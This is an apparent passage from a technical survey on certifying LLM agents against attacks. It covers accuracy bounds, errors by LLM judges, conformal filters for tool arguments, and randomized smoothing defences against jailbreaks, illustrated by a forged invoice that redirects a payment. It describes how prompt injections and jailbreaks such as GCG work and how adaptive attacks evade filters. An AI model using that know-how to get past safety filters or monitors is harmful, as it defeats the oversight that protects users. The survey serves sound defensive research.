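The study appeared in October 2025 as *Quantifying Distributional Robustness of Agentic Tool-Selection*, with the method named ToolCert. That version reported a lower bound on accuracy, which it described as "formally quantifying the agent's worst-case performance". A later version, *Certifying Robustness of Agent Tool-Selection Under Adversarial Attacks*, renamed the method CATS and made the same claim. The current version reports an upper bound, conditional on the stated distribution of tools.

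The change corrects an error. Let $p_{\min}$ be the success rate under the worst perturbation in a budget that contains everything $\Delta$ can produce, and let $L$ and $U$ be the lower and upper bounds from the trials. A minimum cannot exceed an average, so

$$p_{\min} \;\le\; p_\Delta \;\le\; U,$$

where the second inequality holds at the stated confidence level. The lower bound gives only $L \le p_\Delta$, and $p_{\min}$ can lie anywhere below that.

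The table's upper bound of 0.37 from 1,000 trials corresponds to a lower bound of about 0.32. Someone who sampled only the generator without feedback could therefore have correctly certified that the selector succeeds against it at least 32% of the time. This would not have been a worst-case bound, because the generator with feedback inserts the same number of tools over the same number of rounds and holds success to 20% or less. The low lower bounds in the first version did not prove fragility either, since zero is a valid lower bound for every agent, including a perfect one.

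Yeon and colleagues tested a retriever that merges near-duplicate tools, and the bound for crowded shortlists rose from 0.20 to 0.45. When they let the generator adapt to the defence, the bound fell to 0.24. The first experiment alone would have greatly overstated the defence's effect against an informed attacker.

An upper bound is also informative only if the sampled attacker often wins. If an agent survives all 1,000 trials, the upper bound on the agent's success rate is 1, which rules nothing out. Nazeri and colleagues found the same limit in a test where a model produced no harmful output in any sample, so the exact lower bound on its rate of harm was zero. They note that getting a bound above zero for a rare failure takes an exceedingly large number of samples. The method can therefore show that an agent is weak, but for a strong agent it gives only a lower bound on the success rate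 against the attacker that the certifier chose.

### Random changes that keep the meaning

The lower bound is the useful one when nobody is attacking, for example when suppliers word their invoices differently or staff make typing errors. The concern in these cases is that the certifier's paraphrases may differ from real ones.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation*, quantify the effect of such a mismatch. They test a model on many paraphrases of a question to check whether further training has made it worse at answering that question. For one paraphrase generator, the lower bound after $t$ paraphrases without a failure is $\eta^{1/t}$, where $1-\eta$ is the confidence level, and a single failure sets it to zero. They prove that the bound remains valid even if the certifier checks it after every paraphrase and stops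 at any point.

With several generators, they report the smallest of the separate bounds and need not divide $\eta$ among the generators. This smallest bound can exceed the worst generator's true rate only if that generator's own bound does too, which happens with probability at most $\eta$. For a budget of only 1,000 alterations, the same argument reduces the number of clean runs needed per alteration from 986 to 299 for a claim of 99%.

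Real paraphrases may follow none of the sampled distributions. Wang and colleagues measure the gap by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the real distribution is within distance $r$ of a mixture of the sampled ones, the guarantee falls from $L$ to $L - r$. For example, a bound of 0.99 with $r = 0.05$ becomes 0.94. The audit does not estimate $r$, so anyone using the bound has to justify a value separately. The result is useless against an attacker, who can always send one wording that the generator would produce once in a million tries. The distance is then 0.999999, and the guarantee drops to zero.

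Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, obtain certificates for random changes from the model's internal scores. Their tasks are mostly classifications in which the first generated token is the answer. Let $\rho$ be the margin by which the correct answer outscores its nearest rival on the clean prompt. A random change of format or a typo shifts this margin by a random amount with mean $\mu$ and variance $V$. In its simplest form the argument is Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds how often a random quantity strays far from its mean. If $\rho + \mu$ is positive,

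$$\Pr[\text{the answer changes}] \;\le\; \frac{V}{(\rho+\mu)^2}.$$

To guarantee the right answer on at least 90% of random variants, the average margin $\rho+\mu$ must be at least $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ standard deviations. Earlier work focused on reducing the standard deviation. Zhou and colleagues found that $\mu$ matters too, because changes that look neutral to a person often shift a model's scores in a consistent direction. They fit a linear correction, which they call debiasing, that subtracts the expected shift.

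The tests used three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Before the correction, the method certified between 7.9% and 9.4% of prompts against format changes, depending on the model, and between 8.8% and 32.4% against typos, invisible characters and stray markup. After the correction, it certified 17.4% to 55.7% against format changes and 13.5% to 63.8% against the other perturbations. Accuracy on clean prompts fell by 1% to 16% on average. Certified prompts kept nearly perfect accuracy under perturbation, well above the guaranteed 90%, so the certificates are conservative. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which a department that rents a hosted model does not have.

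An approach that takes less computation is to ask the same question several ways. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) certifies a yes-or-no decision if the answers to $k$ paraphrases agree by a sufficient margin. This checks a form of invariance, so a decision can be certified even when the model gives the same wrong answer to every paraphrase.

### When the judge is wrong

All these counts depend on a judge, which is often another language model. In LLMCert-T, a rule first rejects obviously wrong tools, and the model Qwen2.5-72B judges the rest. Yeon and colleagues had people label 200 outcomes, and the judge agreed with them on 186 (93%). It passed 8 bad outcomes and failed 6 good ones.

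They then corrected the upper bound for the bad outcomes that the judge had passed. The bound moved from 0.20 to 0.18 for plausible but useless tools and from 0.20 to 0.15 for crowded shortlists. But these errors make an upper bound too high, which is harmless. The dangerous errors are good outcomes that the judge failed, since

$$\text{true success rate} \;\le\; \text{judged success rate} + \text{rate of wrongly failed outcomes}.$$

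For plausible but useless tools, the audit found one such error among 40 outcomes, so the error rate could be as high as 11% at 95% confidence. Adding this to the published bound of 0.20 gives an upper bound of 0.31, at a combined confidence of 90%. The selectors still look poor, but the new bound is about 50% larger than the published one.

The general correction dates from 1978. Let $f$ be the true failure rate, $t$ the share of real failures that the judge flags, and $u$ the share of correct outputs that it flags by mistake. The judge then flags a share

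$$g = u + (t-u)\,f, \qquad\text{so}\qquad f = \frac{g-u}{t-u}.$$

Both *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) recover the true rate this way, estimating $t$ and $u$ from human-labelled outputs. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the relation into a test. To certify a failure rate below $\alpha$, it compares the flagged rate with $u + (t-u)\alpha$, lowering that threshold to allow for error in the estimates.

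The allowance can be larger than the effect of the tolerated failures on the judge's flag rate. Suppose the accounts department tolerates a 1% failure rate, and its judge flags 90% of real failures and 2% of correct outputs. The threshold is $0.02 + 0.88 \times 0.01$, or 2.88%. Suppose also that people have labelled 400 correct outputs and 50 failures to measure the judge, which then rates 10,000 further runs. The allowance lowers the threshold to about 1.7%, so a perfect agent would fail the test, because the judge wrongly flags 2% of its outputs. If those 400 correct outputs had been a random sample of the agent's own runs, they would have certified it at 1% without a judge, since 299 runs with no failures are enough. Feng and colleagues likewise find that a judge beats direct human labelling only if it is accurate enough. One of their main comparisons tolerates a 25% failure rate, at which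 a 2% rate of false alarms matters much less.

When the judge is weak, $t$ is close to $u$, so the denominator is close to zero and the corrected estimate becomes unstable, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. The same paper notes that reusing one measurement of the judge for several models assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for each. This assumption may also fail for perturbed runs, because a forged invoice that deceives the agent may also deceive a judge that reads it, and the judge's error rate on honest invoices does not measure this effect.

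The correction fails if the judge never flags anything. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studies a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent's automated check reported no failures in 100 conversations, so a certifier who trusted it could have claimed a success rate of at least 97% with 95% confidence. Human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in the same conversations. In a set of 220 conversations, the language model in the pipeline noted a suspected bug in 125, but the check responded only to crashes and hard-coded tests, so none of the notes counted. An audit therefore has to cover the whole path from the output to the recorded verdict, including the code around the model.

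The certifier can instead bound the judge's miss rate directly. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) does this for a judge that screens inputs for attacks. The method tests several candidate prompts for the judge on a set of labelled attacks and computes an exact upper bound on the miss rate of each. It divides the allowed error probability among the candidates so that the guarantee still holds for whichever prompt is chosen. With 20 candidates, certifying a miss rate of at most 1% requires the judge to catch all of 597 labelled attacks, compared with 299 for a single prompt. The proof assumes that the labelled attacks are independent draws from one distribution, and there is no reason to expect future attacks to follow that distribution.

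### Conformal thresholds for a single decision

The bounds above describe an agent as it is, whereas conformal prediction sets a threshold to achieve a chosen error rate. Suppose the department has 99 past invoices with known correct amounts, and a score that is high when an amount fits the documents badly. The department computes the score of each correct amount and uses the 95th smallest as its threshold. For a new invoice, it keeps every candidate amount whose score does not exceed the threshold. If the new invoice is like the old ones, the score of its correct amount is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so the correct amount is kept with probability at least 95%.

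The agent pays an invoice if exactly one amount remains and otherwise refers it to a person. It can then pay a wrong amount on at most 5% of all invoices, but the error rate among the invoices it pays can be far higher. If it refers 90% of all invoices, up to half of its payments could be wrong without breaking the guarantee.

The rule needs a graded score. *Certifying LLM Agent Risks in Diverse Scenarios* (Zhang and Kang) applies a quantile of this kind to the yes-or-no outcomes of a coding agent that failed 14.2% of its tasks, and reports a bound of 15.4%. The 95% quantile of a list of zeros and ones is itself zero or one, and here it is one because more than 5% of the tasks failed. The formula therefore gives a vacuous bound, and the reported figure cannot come from it.

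Conformal risk control extends the idea to any loss that can only grow as the threshold is relaxed. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, use it to filter the arguments of a tool call, and their opening example is an invoice whose hidden text redirects the payment to a new account. Each field gets a score for how much it resembles untrusted text compared with the user's own request. The filter allows fields with scores up to a threshold $\tau$. The loss $L_i(\tau)$ is 1 if the filter allows field $i$ and an attacker has changed it against the user's intent. From $n$ labelled fields, the method picks the largest threshold that satisfies

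$$\frac{1}{n+1}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\tau) + 1\Big) \;\le\; \alpha.$$

The added 1 is the largest possible loss for the next field, used because its actual loss is unknown. If we knew that loss and chose the threshold using all $n+1$ fields, their average loss would be at most $\alpha$. Each field is equally likely to be the new one, so the new field's expected loss would also be at most $\alpha$. The actual threshold is at least as strict, so it cannot increase the loss.

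Even with no losses in the data, the left side is $1/(n+1)$, so a 1% limit requires at least 99 labelled fields. That is a third of the 299 that the binomial bound requires, but the guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average over possible calibration sets. A particular set can still give a threshold whose error rate exceeds 1%. Rahman and colleagues also give a version with a stated confidence level, which requires about 300 fields.

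Their main point is that a limit on the violation rate across all fields can fail to protect target fields, such as a recipient or an account number. Targets made up about 12% of the fields in their data, so if every violation falls on a target, a 1% overall limit permits violations in about 8% of targets. In one benchmark, a filter with a 10% overall limit had a violation rate of 2.9% across all fields, yet it let through every attacked target field. They therefore set a separate threshold for each field role. Credentials were too rare for this, with at most 22 labelled examples per model, so the method pools them with other high-risk fields and certifies only the group as a whole.

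With separate thresholds and a 1% limit, violations of target fields were between 0.0% and 0.3% across six models. The filter also altered or blocked 30.6% of harmless fields, because its score separates attacked fields from harmless ones only moderately well. Task success fell from 35.1% without a defence to 25.2% when the filter replaced suspicious values with trusted ones, and to 9.9% when it rejected the call. These figures come from recorded runs, so they do not include what an agent would have done after a rejected call.

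The certified rate also depends on how common attacks are, because it counts honest and attacked fields together. In the benchmarks, 85% to 94% of target fields were under attack. If attackers forge only one invoice in a thousand, a filter that lets everything through has a violation rate of 0.1% and meets a 1% limit. Rahman and colleagues offer a variant that avoids this problem by calibrating only on attacked fields, which makes it the better choice for a payment system.

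### Exchangeability and the attacker

Conformal guarantees require exchangeability, which means that shuffling the order of the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable. Ordinary drift can break exchangeability, for example when the department takes on foreign suppliers. An attacker breaks it on purpose by watching what the filter blocks and sending something else.

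Rahman and colleagues simulated this with attacks in which the fraudulent value no longer appeared word for word in the text the agent had read. The score depends heavily on such copying, and its ability to rank attacked fields above honest ones fell from 0.76 to 0.39, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A comparison filter, modelled on an earlier defence and kept at the threshold that suited ordinary attacks, let through violations in 4.8% of target fields on average and 60% in the worst case, against a limit of 2%.

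Thresholds set separately for each role held up better under other changes. The frozen thresholds let through no violations of target fields in eight new combinations of attack and model. They also stayed within the 2% limit in all 24 conditions that used sets of tools absent from calibration. Rahman and colleagues call this an empirical result, not a certificate.

In theory, a weaker guarantee still holds after the distribution changes, by the same subtraction that Wang and colleagues use for paraphrases. If the new distribution lies within total variation distance $r$ of the old one, the expected loss is at most $\alpha + r$. This bound is loose. In one experiment with a gradually worsening score, a frozen threshold exceeded its 2% limit only once the distance reached about 0.41, where the formula would have allowed more than 40%. The bound also requires a limit on $r$, and no such limit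 exists for an attacker who can switch to a wholly new method.

Recalibration restores the guarantee but requires labelled examples of the new attack. After recalibration, violations under the reworded attacks fell to 0.04%, but with the nearly uninformative score the filter interfered with 84% of harmless fields. For a new kind of forgery, the first labelled examples are likely to be invoices that the department has already paid.

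## Worst-case bounds for a single model call

A thief can choose any wording for a forged invoice, including wording unlikely under the certifier's distribution, so a worst-case guarantee has to cover texts that nobody has tested. Randomized smoothing provides such a guarantee by using a program that runs the model on many randomly altered copies of the text and returns the most common answer. A small change to the text changes few of the copies, so it can move the vote only a little. The argument relies only on how the program makes the copies, so it works for any model, including one that the department rents and cannot inspect.

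### The masking bound

Let $x$ be a text of $n$ tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To make a masked copy of $x$, the program keeps the tokens at $k$ randomly chosen positions and replaces all the others with a mask symbol. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model gives the right answer on such a copy.

An attacker now substitutes up to $d$ tokens, which turns $x$ into $x'$. Imagine that the program picks the same positions in both texts. If the kept positions miss all the substituted ones, the two masked copies are identical, and the model answers them with the same probabilities. Of the $\binom{n}{k}$ possible choices, at least $\binom{n-d}{k}$ miss the substituted tokens. Only the other copies can change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so

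$$|p(x)-p(x')| \;\le\; 1-\frac{\binom{n-d}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

For $n=100$, $k=10$ and $d=3$, the fraction is $\frac{90\cdot 89\cdot 88}{100\cdot 99\cdot 98} \approx 0.727$, so three substitutions can change the success rate by at most 0.273. A model that is right on 80% of the masked copies of the original text is therefore right on more than 52% of the masked copies of any text that differs in three tokens, and the right answer still wins the vote. With four substitutions the guaranteed share falls to 45%, which is too low to guarantee a win. Even for a model that answered every masked copy correctly, the guarantee would cover only six substitutions at this masking rate.

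The bound also applies in reverse, from the invoice the department received to the one the supplier sent, which the department may never see. If an answer wins 80% of the copies of the received text, it also wins a majority of the copies of every text within three substitutions, including the supplier's original. The department can pay when the margin is wide enough and otherwise refer the case.

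The guarantee applies to the vote, since a single copy might be right only 52% of the time. At that share, the vote needs about 3,400 copies to be right with 99% probability. The certifier also has to estimate the 80% from a sample. If 800 of 1,000 copies are right, the exact lower bound at 95% confidence is about 77.8%, which leaves 50.4% after three substitutions. If 80 of 100 are right, the lower bound is about 72%, enough to keep a majority after two substitutions but not three.

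### A tenth of an invoice

The drawback is that the model sees only a tenth of its input. Some tasks allow this, such as identifying the topic of a news article, which many of its words indicate. But the amount on an invoice usually appears in one place. If "4,800" is a single token that occurs once, nine in ten masked copies hide it, and a model that is right whenever it sees the token and wrong otherwise succeeds 10% of the time. To reach 80%, the amount would have to appear in about 15 of the 100 positions. Masking fewer tokens makes the text easier to read but quickly weakens the bound. If the program keeps half of the tokens, a single substitution can change the success rate by 0.5.

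*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives a general form of this limit for a program that masks each token independently with probability $\beta$. Let $K$ be the smallest number of tokens whose loss removes the information that the answer depends on. The program masks all $K$ of them with probability $\beta^K$, so its success rate on the original input is at most $1-\beta^K$. An attack on $d$ tokens can lower this rate by $1-\beta^d$. The guaranteed success rate under attack is therefore at most $\beta^d-\beta^K$, which is positive only if $d$ is smaller than $K$. Masking thus cannot certify an answer against an attacker who can rewrite all $K$ tokens, and it certifies nothing when the answer depends on an amount that occupies one token.

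A second model can fill in the hidden words before the main model reads the text, as in the self-denoising method, which covers attacks that replace up to a set percentage of the words. The bound still holds if the second model sees only the masked copy, because identical masked copies lead to the same distribution of filled-in texts. The second model may restore grammar and common phrases, but it can only guess an amount that does not appear in the masked copy.

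### From free text to yes or no

A vote requires answers that a program can count, and two correct replies from a language model rarely match word for word. Chen and colleagues describe three ways around this problem:

- **Smooth a safety detector.** The detector reads the prompt and labels it harmful or harmless, so there is no free text to count.
- **Certify the first word.** Many jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse, aim to make the reply begin with "sure". A bound on the probability of that word covers such attacks and no others.
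- **Add a judge.** Model and judge together form one function from a text to a yes-or-no value, so the masking bound applies to them without change.

The last option suits properties of an agent's output. For the invoice, the judge can be a simple check that the reply gives 4,800 euros. But Chen and colleagues test only the detector and warn that certifying a model's own output may remain difficult in practice.

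*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) covers models that take an image and text as input. A judge model groups replies with the same meaning, and the largest group wins the vote. For a robot with a fixed list of commands, such as "gripper-open", each command is its own group. An agent that chooses among a few fixed tool calls would be similar.

Seferis and colleagues correct for judge error with the 1978 formula for a judge that is as likely to reject a good reply as to accept a bad one. Let $q$ be the certifier's lower bound on the share of replies that the judge approves. They prove that if $q$ is above one half, it is also a valid lower bound on the share of good replies, as long as the judge's error rate, which need not be known, is below one half. The proof fails if the two kinds of error are not equally likely. For example, if only 45%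 of replies are good, a judge that never rejects a good reply but accepts 20% of bad ones approves 56% of all replies, and the certificate wrongly indicates that most replies are good.

The certifier needs this correction only on copies of the original text. Whether a reply is actually correct also depends only on the masked copy and the model's random draws, so the true success rate cannot change by more than the masking bound. The judge's errors on attacked texts matter if the judge takes part in the vote, as it does in the defence that popularised smoothing for language models.

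### SmoothLLM and fragile attacks

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) proposed a defence against jailbreaks in *SmoothLLM*. One such attack, GCG, runs an automated search for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. Robey and colleagues found that these strings stop working after small changes. SmoothLLM therefore randomly changes a percentage of the characters in each of $N$ copies of the prompt and has the model answer all of them. A judge decides which replies are jailbroken, and the program returns a reply that agrees with the majority.

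The proof assumes that the attacker's suffix is "$k$-unstable", where $k$ now counts changed characters: the jailbreak fails whenever at least $k$ characters of the suffix differ. If the request has $u$ characters and the suffix $v$, and the program changes $w$ characters in total, a copy is safe with probability

$$\alpha = 1-\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \binom{u}{w-j}\binom{v}{j}\Big/\binom{u+v}{w}.$$

The sum is the probability that fewer than $k$ of the changes are in the suffix. The probability that the vote stops the attack then follows from the binomial distribution with $N$ trials.

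This assumption is about the attack, whereas the masking bound assumes nothing about the attacker except the number of substitutions. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) tested it on two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama2 and Vicuna, using 500 malicious prompts and two attacks, GCG and PAIR (which refines the wording of a request over several rounds). The attack success rate fell exponentially as more characters changed, but it levelled off above zero. One fitted curve was $0.292\,e^{-0.376k}+0.013$, so under this fit no value of $k$ satisfies the assumption.

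Kumarappan and Mehrotra replace this assumption with a probabilistic one. They call a suffix "$(k,\varepsilon)$-unstable" if the jailbreak succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$ once at least $k$ characters have changed. This multiplies the formula for $\alpha$ by $1-\varepsilon$. In their example, the prompt has 240 characters, including a 100-character suffix, and the program changes 24 of them. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the fitted curve gives $k=6$. At least six of the changes land in the suffix with probability 0.978, so each copy is safe with probability at least 0.929. A vote over three copies then stops the attack at least 98.5% of the time, above the target of 95%. They suggest using ten copies.

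The step from the curve to $\varepsilon$ is weak because the curve averages over many suffixes, while the definition concerns the particular suffix that the attacker sends. An average success rate of 5% could mean that every suffix still works after 5% of the random changes, or that 5% of suffixes work after every change. In the second case, the vote does not protect against those suffixes, and an attacker would choose one of them. The result is therefore a distributional guarantee over the attacks in the test set. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that their fitted values may not carry over to other attacks and models, and they assume that the attacker does not adapt to the random copies.

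Failed attacks are not strong evidence of safety either. Chen and colleagues attacked models behind SmoothLLM with full knowledge of the defence, and the models still refused 62% to 68% of harmful requests. They consider these rates too optimistic because SmoothLLM's randomness makes the attacker's search harder without necessarily removing the weakness.

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces the random characters with rewrites that keep the prompt's meaning. It reports the best trade-off between robustness and ordinary performance among the defences it compared, on three models and three attacks. There is no bound like the masking one for rewriting by a language model, because nobody can calculate how often the original and altered prompts would lead to the same rewrite.

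### The knapsack bound

Chen and colleagues calculate the lowest success rate that any model could have on noisy copies of the altered text, given only its success rate $p_A$ on noisy copies of the original. The worst possible model is right on the copies that the altered text is least likely to produce relative to the original. To find it, the certifier sorts the possible copies by their probability under the altered text divided by their probability under the original, lowest first. It selects copies in that order until their probabilities under the original add up to $p_A$, then adds up the probabilities of the same copies under the altered text to get the bound. This is the greedy solution to the fractional knapsack problem, which fills a bag of fixed capacity with the best-value items first.

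With independent masking, the ratio is 0 for copies that show a substituted token and 1 for all the others. The result is

$$p(x') \;\ge\; p_A-(1-\beta^d).$$

At $\beta=0.9$ and $d=3$, $\beta^d$ is 0.729, almost the same as the 0.727 above. The calculation also proves that no bound based only on $p_A$ can be tighter. For the same $p_A$, replacing tokens with random ones from the vocabulary gives a bound at least as strong as masking does, but the two bounds are nearly equal when the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens.

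The experiments certify that a detector still flags a harmful request after an attacker changes some of its tokens. On 50 requests from the AdvBench collection, a detector built on GPT-4o was certified to withstand an average of 2.02 substitutions anywhere in the request, and one built on Llama-3-8B, 1.54. In another test, Chen and colleagues added 20 repetitions of a padding string and applied noise to everything after the first ten tokens. The Llama detector was then certified to withstand 6.41 substitutions within the noisy region. None of these figures applies to insertions, deletions or a complete system.

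Both figures depend on a very low threshold. The detector raises an alarm if its average score over the noisy copies reaches 0.000046, which for a yes-or-no detector means about one copy in 22,000. For masking with $\beta=0.1$, the formula determines how reliable the detector has to be on the original request:

| Substitutions to withstand | Share of copies the detector must flag | Copies needed, no misses, 99% confidence |
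|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.005% | 44 |
| 2 | 99.005% | 461 |
| 3 | 99.905% | 4,825 |
| 4 | 99.995% | about 85,300 |
| 5 | impossible | |

At this setting, the masking certificate can cover at most four substitutions, however good the detector is. Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times so that the harmful content appeared in many places. By their annotation, the repeated requests stayed harmful after losing 14.6 tokens on average, but the average certified number was only 3.88. It fell to zero when they raised the threshold to 0.1 or 0.5.

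A low threshold also increases the computation the filter needs. A disguised request within the certified budget might be flagged on only one copy in 22,000, so the filter has to examine about 100,000 copies of every incoming prompt for a 99% chance of flagging at least one. It must also flag almost no copies of a harmless prompt. Chen and colleagues set the threshold on harmless prompts from a public benchmark and state that this does not independently measure the false alarm rate.

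### CluCERT

The masking bound treats every visible substitution as fatal. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, try to certify more by measuring how often a visible substitution really changes the answer. Their bound is

$$|p(x)-p(x')| \;\le\; \gamma\left(1-\frac{\binom{n-d}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right),$$

where $\gamma$ is the largest probability that the answer changes when the kept words include an altered one. Setting $\gamma=1$ gives the masking bound again.

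The procedure first has a language model rank the words by importance and discards the least important ones. It then hides some of the remaining words at random and replaces them with synonyms. Finally, it groups the resulting texts by meaning and has the model vote on the largest group. With GPT-3.5 and 1,000 altered texts per input, the average certified change was 1.58 words on SST-2 (the sentiment of short texts), 3.51 on AG News (the topic of news articles) and 1.16 on GSM8K (mathematical word problems). Plain masking on the same shortened inputs gave 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80.

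These gains rest on assumptions that an attacker can break. The quantity $\gamma$ is a maximum over all attacks, so nobody can measure it directly, and *CluCERT* uses the model's success rate on the original input instead. This assumes that the model is equally accurate whether or not it sees the altered words. In the example with 100 tokens and 80% accuracy, this assumption alone raises the certified number of substitutions from three to four. But an attacker will alter the words on which the answer depends. A model that needs those words to answer correctly is nearly always right when it sees them, so $\gamma$ should be close to 1.

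The synonyms cause another problem because the proof requires two texts to become identical once the program has hidden the words in which they differ. But a synonym depends on the word it replaces. If the supplier wrote "approved" and the thief changed it to "rejected", the replacements will probably differ too, so the altered word still influences the copy. The certified number also doesn't cover an edit that changes which words the ranking keeps, because it applies to the shortened text.

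Even if the proof held, the result on word problems would show only that the model's answer stays the same under perturbation, not that it is correct, because substituting one word can turn "48 clips" into "58 clips" and change the right answer.

### Images and numbers

Smoothing works more smoothly on pixels and quantities, where small changes have a natural size. The program adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a change of total size $r$ leaves a success rate of at least

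$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $p_A=0.9$ and a change as large as the noise, the rate stays above 61%.

With a scanned invoice, a thief can both alter the pixels and add text to the request. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends the knapsack calculation to this case. If the noise on the text is independent of the noise on the image, as the paper assumes, the probability ratio of a copy is the product of its text ratio and its image ratio, and a single cut-off on that product identifies the worst possible model. Separate certificates for the text and the image do not combine into a joint one, for the same reason that separate certificates for wrong labels and numerical drift fail on payment records.

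LLaVA-Guard, a safety classifier, was tested on 400 memes whose text and image it judged safe separately but unsafe together. On average, the "unsafe" verdict was certified to withstand 3.07 tokens of added text. With one added token, it was also certified to withstand an image change of size 3.76, compared with 3.99 for image-only smoothing. If the attacker could replace tokens anywhere in the text, the average fell to 0.33 tokens. The method certified almost nothing against five or more added tokens. The averages cover only the 100 or so examples on which at least one method certified anything, so they overstate the protection of a typical example.

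The threshold is again 0.000046, but the certificates use only 10,000 copies. If an attack pushed the score down to the threshold, a deployed filter running 10,000 copies would get no alarm from any of them 63% of the time. Delattre, Wu and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack at the certified budget and reached a "safe" rate of about 74%. They count this as consistent with the certificate, because an attack breaks it only by pushing the probability of a "safe" verdict above 99.995%.

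The same method handles tables with numerical and categorical columns, which resemble the typed records that some tools return. On census data, with a simple linear classifier, it certified more than 30% of cases against a numerical change of 1.9 when no categories were altered. When two categories were altered, it certified no cases against numerical changes above 0.75.

*Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studies groups of agents that try to agree on a number. Each agent starts with a number between 0 and 1, reads its neighbours' numbers and asks a language model for its next one. Some agents may misreport their number by up to a fixed amount. Each agent adds Gaussian noise to the numbers it has read, queries the model repeatedly, drops the extreme replies and averages the rest.

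Their theorem divides the possible decisions into regions. If $p_A$ is a lower bound on the probability of the likeliest region and $p_B$ an upper bound on that of the runner-up, the likeliest region stays the same as long as the false reports have a total size below

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

With $\sigma=0.1$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the certified radius is 0.128. The guarantee therefore holds if one neighbour misreports by just under 0.128, or if four each misreport by just under 0.064. The theorem covers one decision by one agent and applies to the most likely region, whereas the agents pass on a trimmed average. Hu and colleagues argue that the stability spreads through the group because repeated queries expose reports that keep changing, but such queries do not expose a malicious agent that always repeats the same false number.

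### The cost in model calls

The published certificates differ widely in how many copies they use and in how much of the vote has to survive an attack:

| Method | Copies per input | Average certified change | Share of copies that must stay right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o | 1,000,000 | 2.02 tokens anywhere | 0.0046% |
| Delattre, Wu and colleagues | 10,000 | 3.07 added tokens, or 0.33 anywhere | 0.0046% |
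| *CluCERT* | 1,000 | 1.16 to 3.51 words | more than any other answer |
| Seferis and colleagues | up to 10,000 | image changes only | 50% |

Using fewer copies shrinks the certificate, often only modestly. When Chen and colleagues recalculated their results for 10,000 copies instead of a million, assuming the same success rates, the average certified number fell from 1.63 to 1.37 for random replacement. For images, Seferis and colleagues found that 100 copies gave about half the certified size that 10,000 gave. The copies can run in parallel. On four A100 graphics processors, 100 copies took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38 seconds. The joint text-and-image certificate took about 500 seconds per input on one H100 processor, and a faster variant with smaller budgets took 44 seconds.

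An agent that makes 20 model calls to settle one invoice would need 20,000 calls if it voted over 1,000 copies each time, and the masking would have to be repeated over the whole run. The confidence level also applies to each input separately, so at 99% confidence, a department that certifies 1,000 invoices a month should expect up to ten of those certificates to be based on an estimate that is too high.

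### A forged document

The larger certified budgets do not carry over to an agent that reads tool outputs. They apply to detecting requests that are harmful from the start and that an attacker tries to disguise. The detector succeeds if even a tiny share of the copies still looks harmful. In the accounts department, the attacker corrupts a genuine document, and the agent has to give the right answer. That answer has to win the vote, so a threshold of one copy in 22,000 is of no use.

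The attack also exceeds every text budget in the table, because the sentence "The buyer has approved a revised total of 48,000 euros" has ten words. It is an insertion, which the substitution bound does not cover, although methods based on edit distance, such as *AdaptDel*, do cover insertions.

A thief who writes the whole invoice can change far more tokens. Suppose the agent reads 1,000 tokens, 200 of them from the invoice. The masking bound can cover 200 substitutions only if each masked copy keeps at most three of the 1,000 tokens, and with three kept, the model would have to answer correctly on nearly 99% of the copies. Masking only the invoice and leaving the prompt and purchase order intact doesn't help, because every copy that shows any part of the invoice shows the thief's text. The bound is then vacuous unless the program hides the invoice completely.

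Small token budgets are better suited to accidental damage, such as a few characters that a scanner misreads, as long as the answer depends on many words. The department could use them to certify that a document is an invoice rather than a complaint, but not that the amount is 4,800 euros. If a thief controls a document, the budget has to be a number of corrupted sources, not tokens.

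## Answers that survive corrupted sources

A certificate against a forged document must hold whatever the document says and however long it is. The usual method is isolation and aggregation, in which the model answers from each source separately and a fixed rule combines the answers. An attacker who controls one source therefore controls only one of those answers, regardless of the source's length.

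A model that reads everything together has no such limit. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) edited the passages that a Llama 3.1 8B system used to check factual claims. The share of fooled answers was 0.4% with no corrupted passage, 35.7% with one, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three.

### RobustRAG

Xiang, Wu and colleagues introduced RobustRAG in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), and they describe it as the first defence with a certificate against corrupted passages. In its simplest version, which handles multiple-choice questions, the system retrieves $k$ passages, the model answers from each one separately, and the system returns the most frequent answer.

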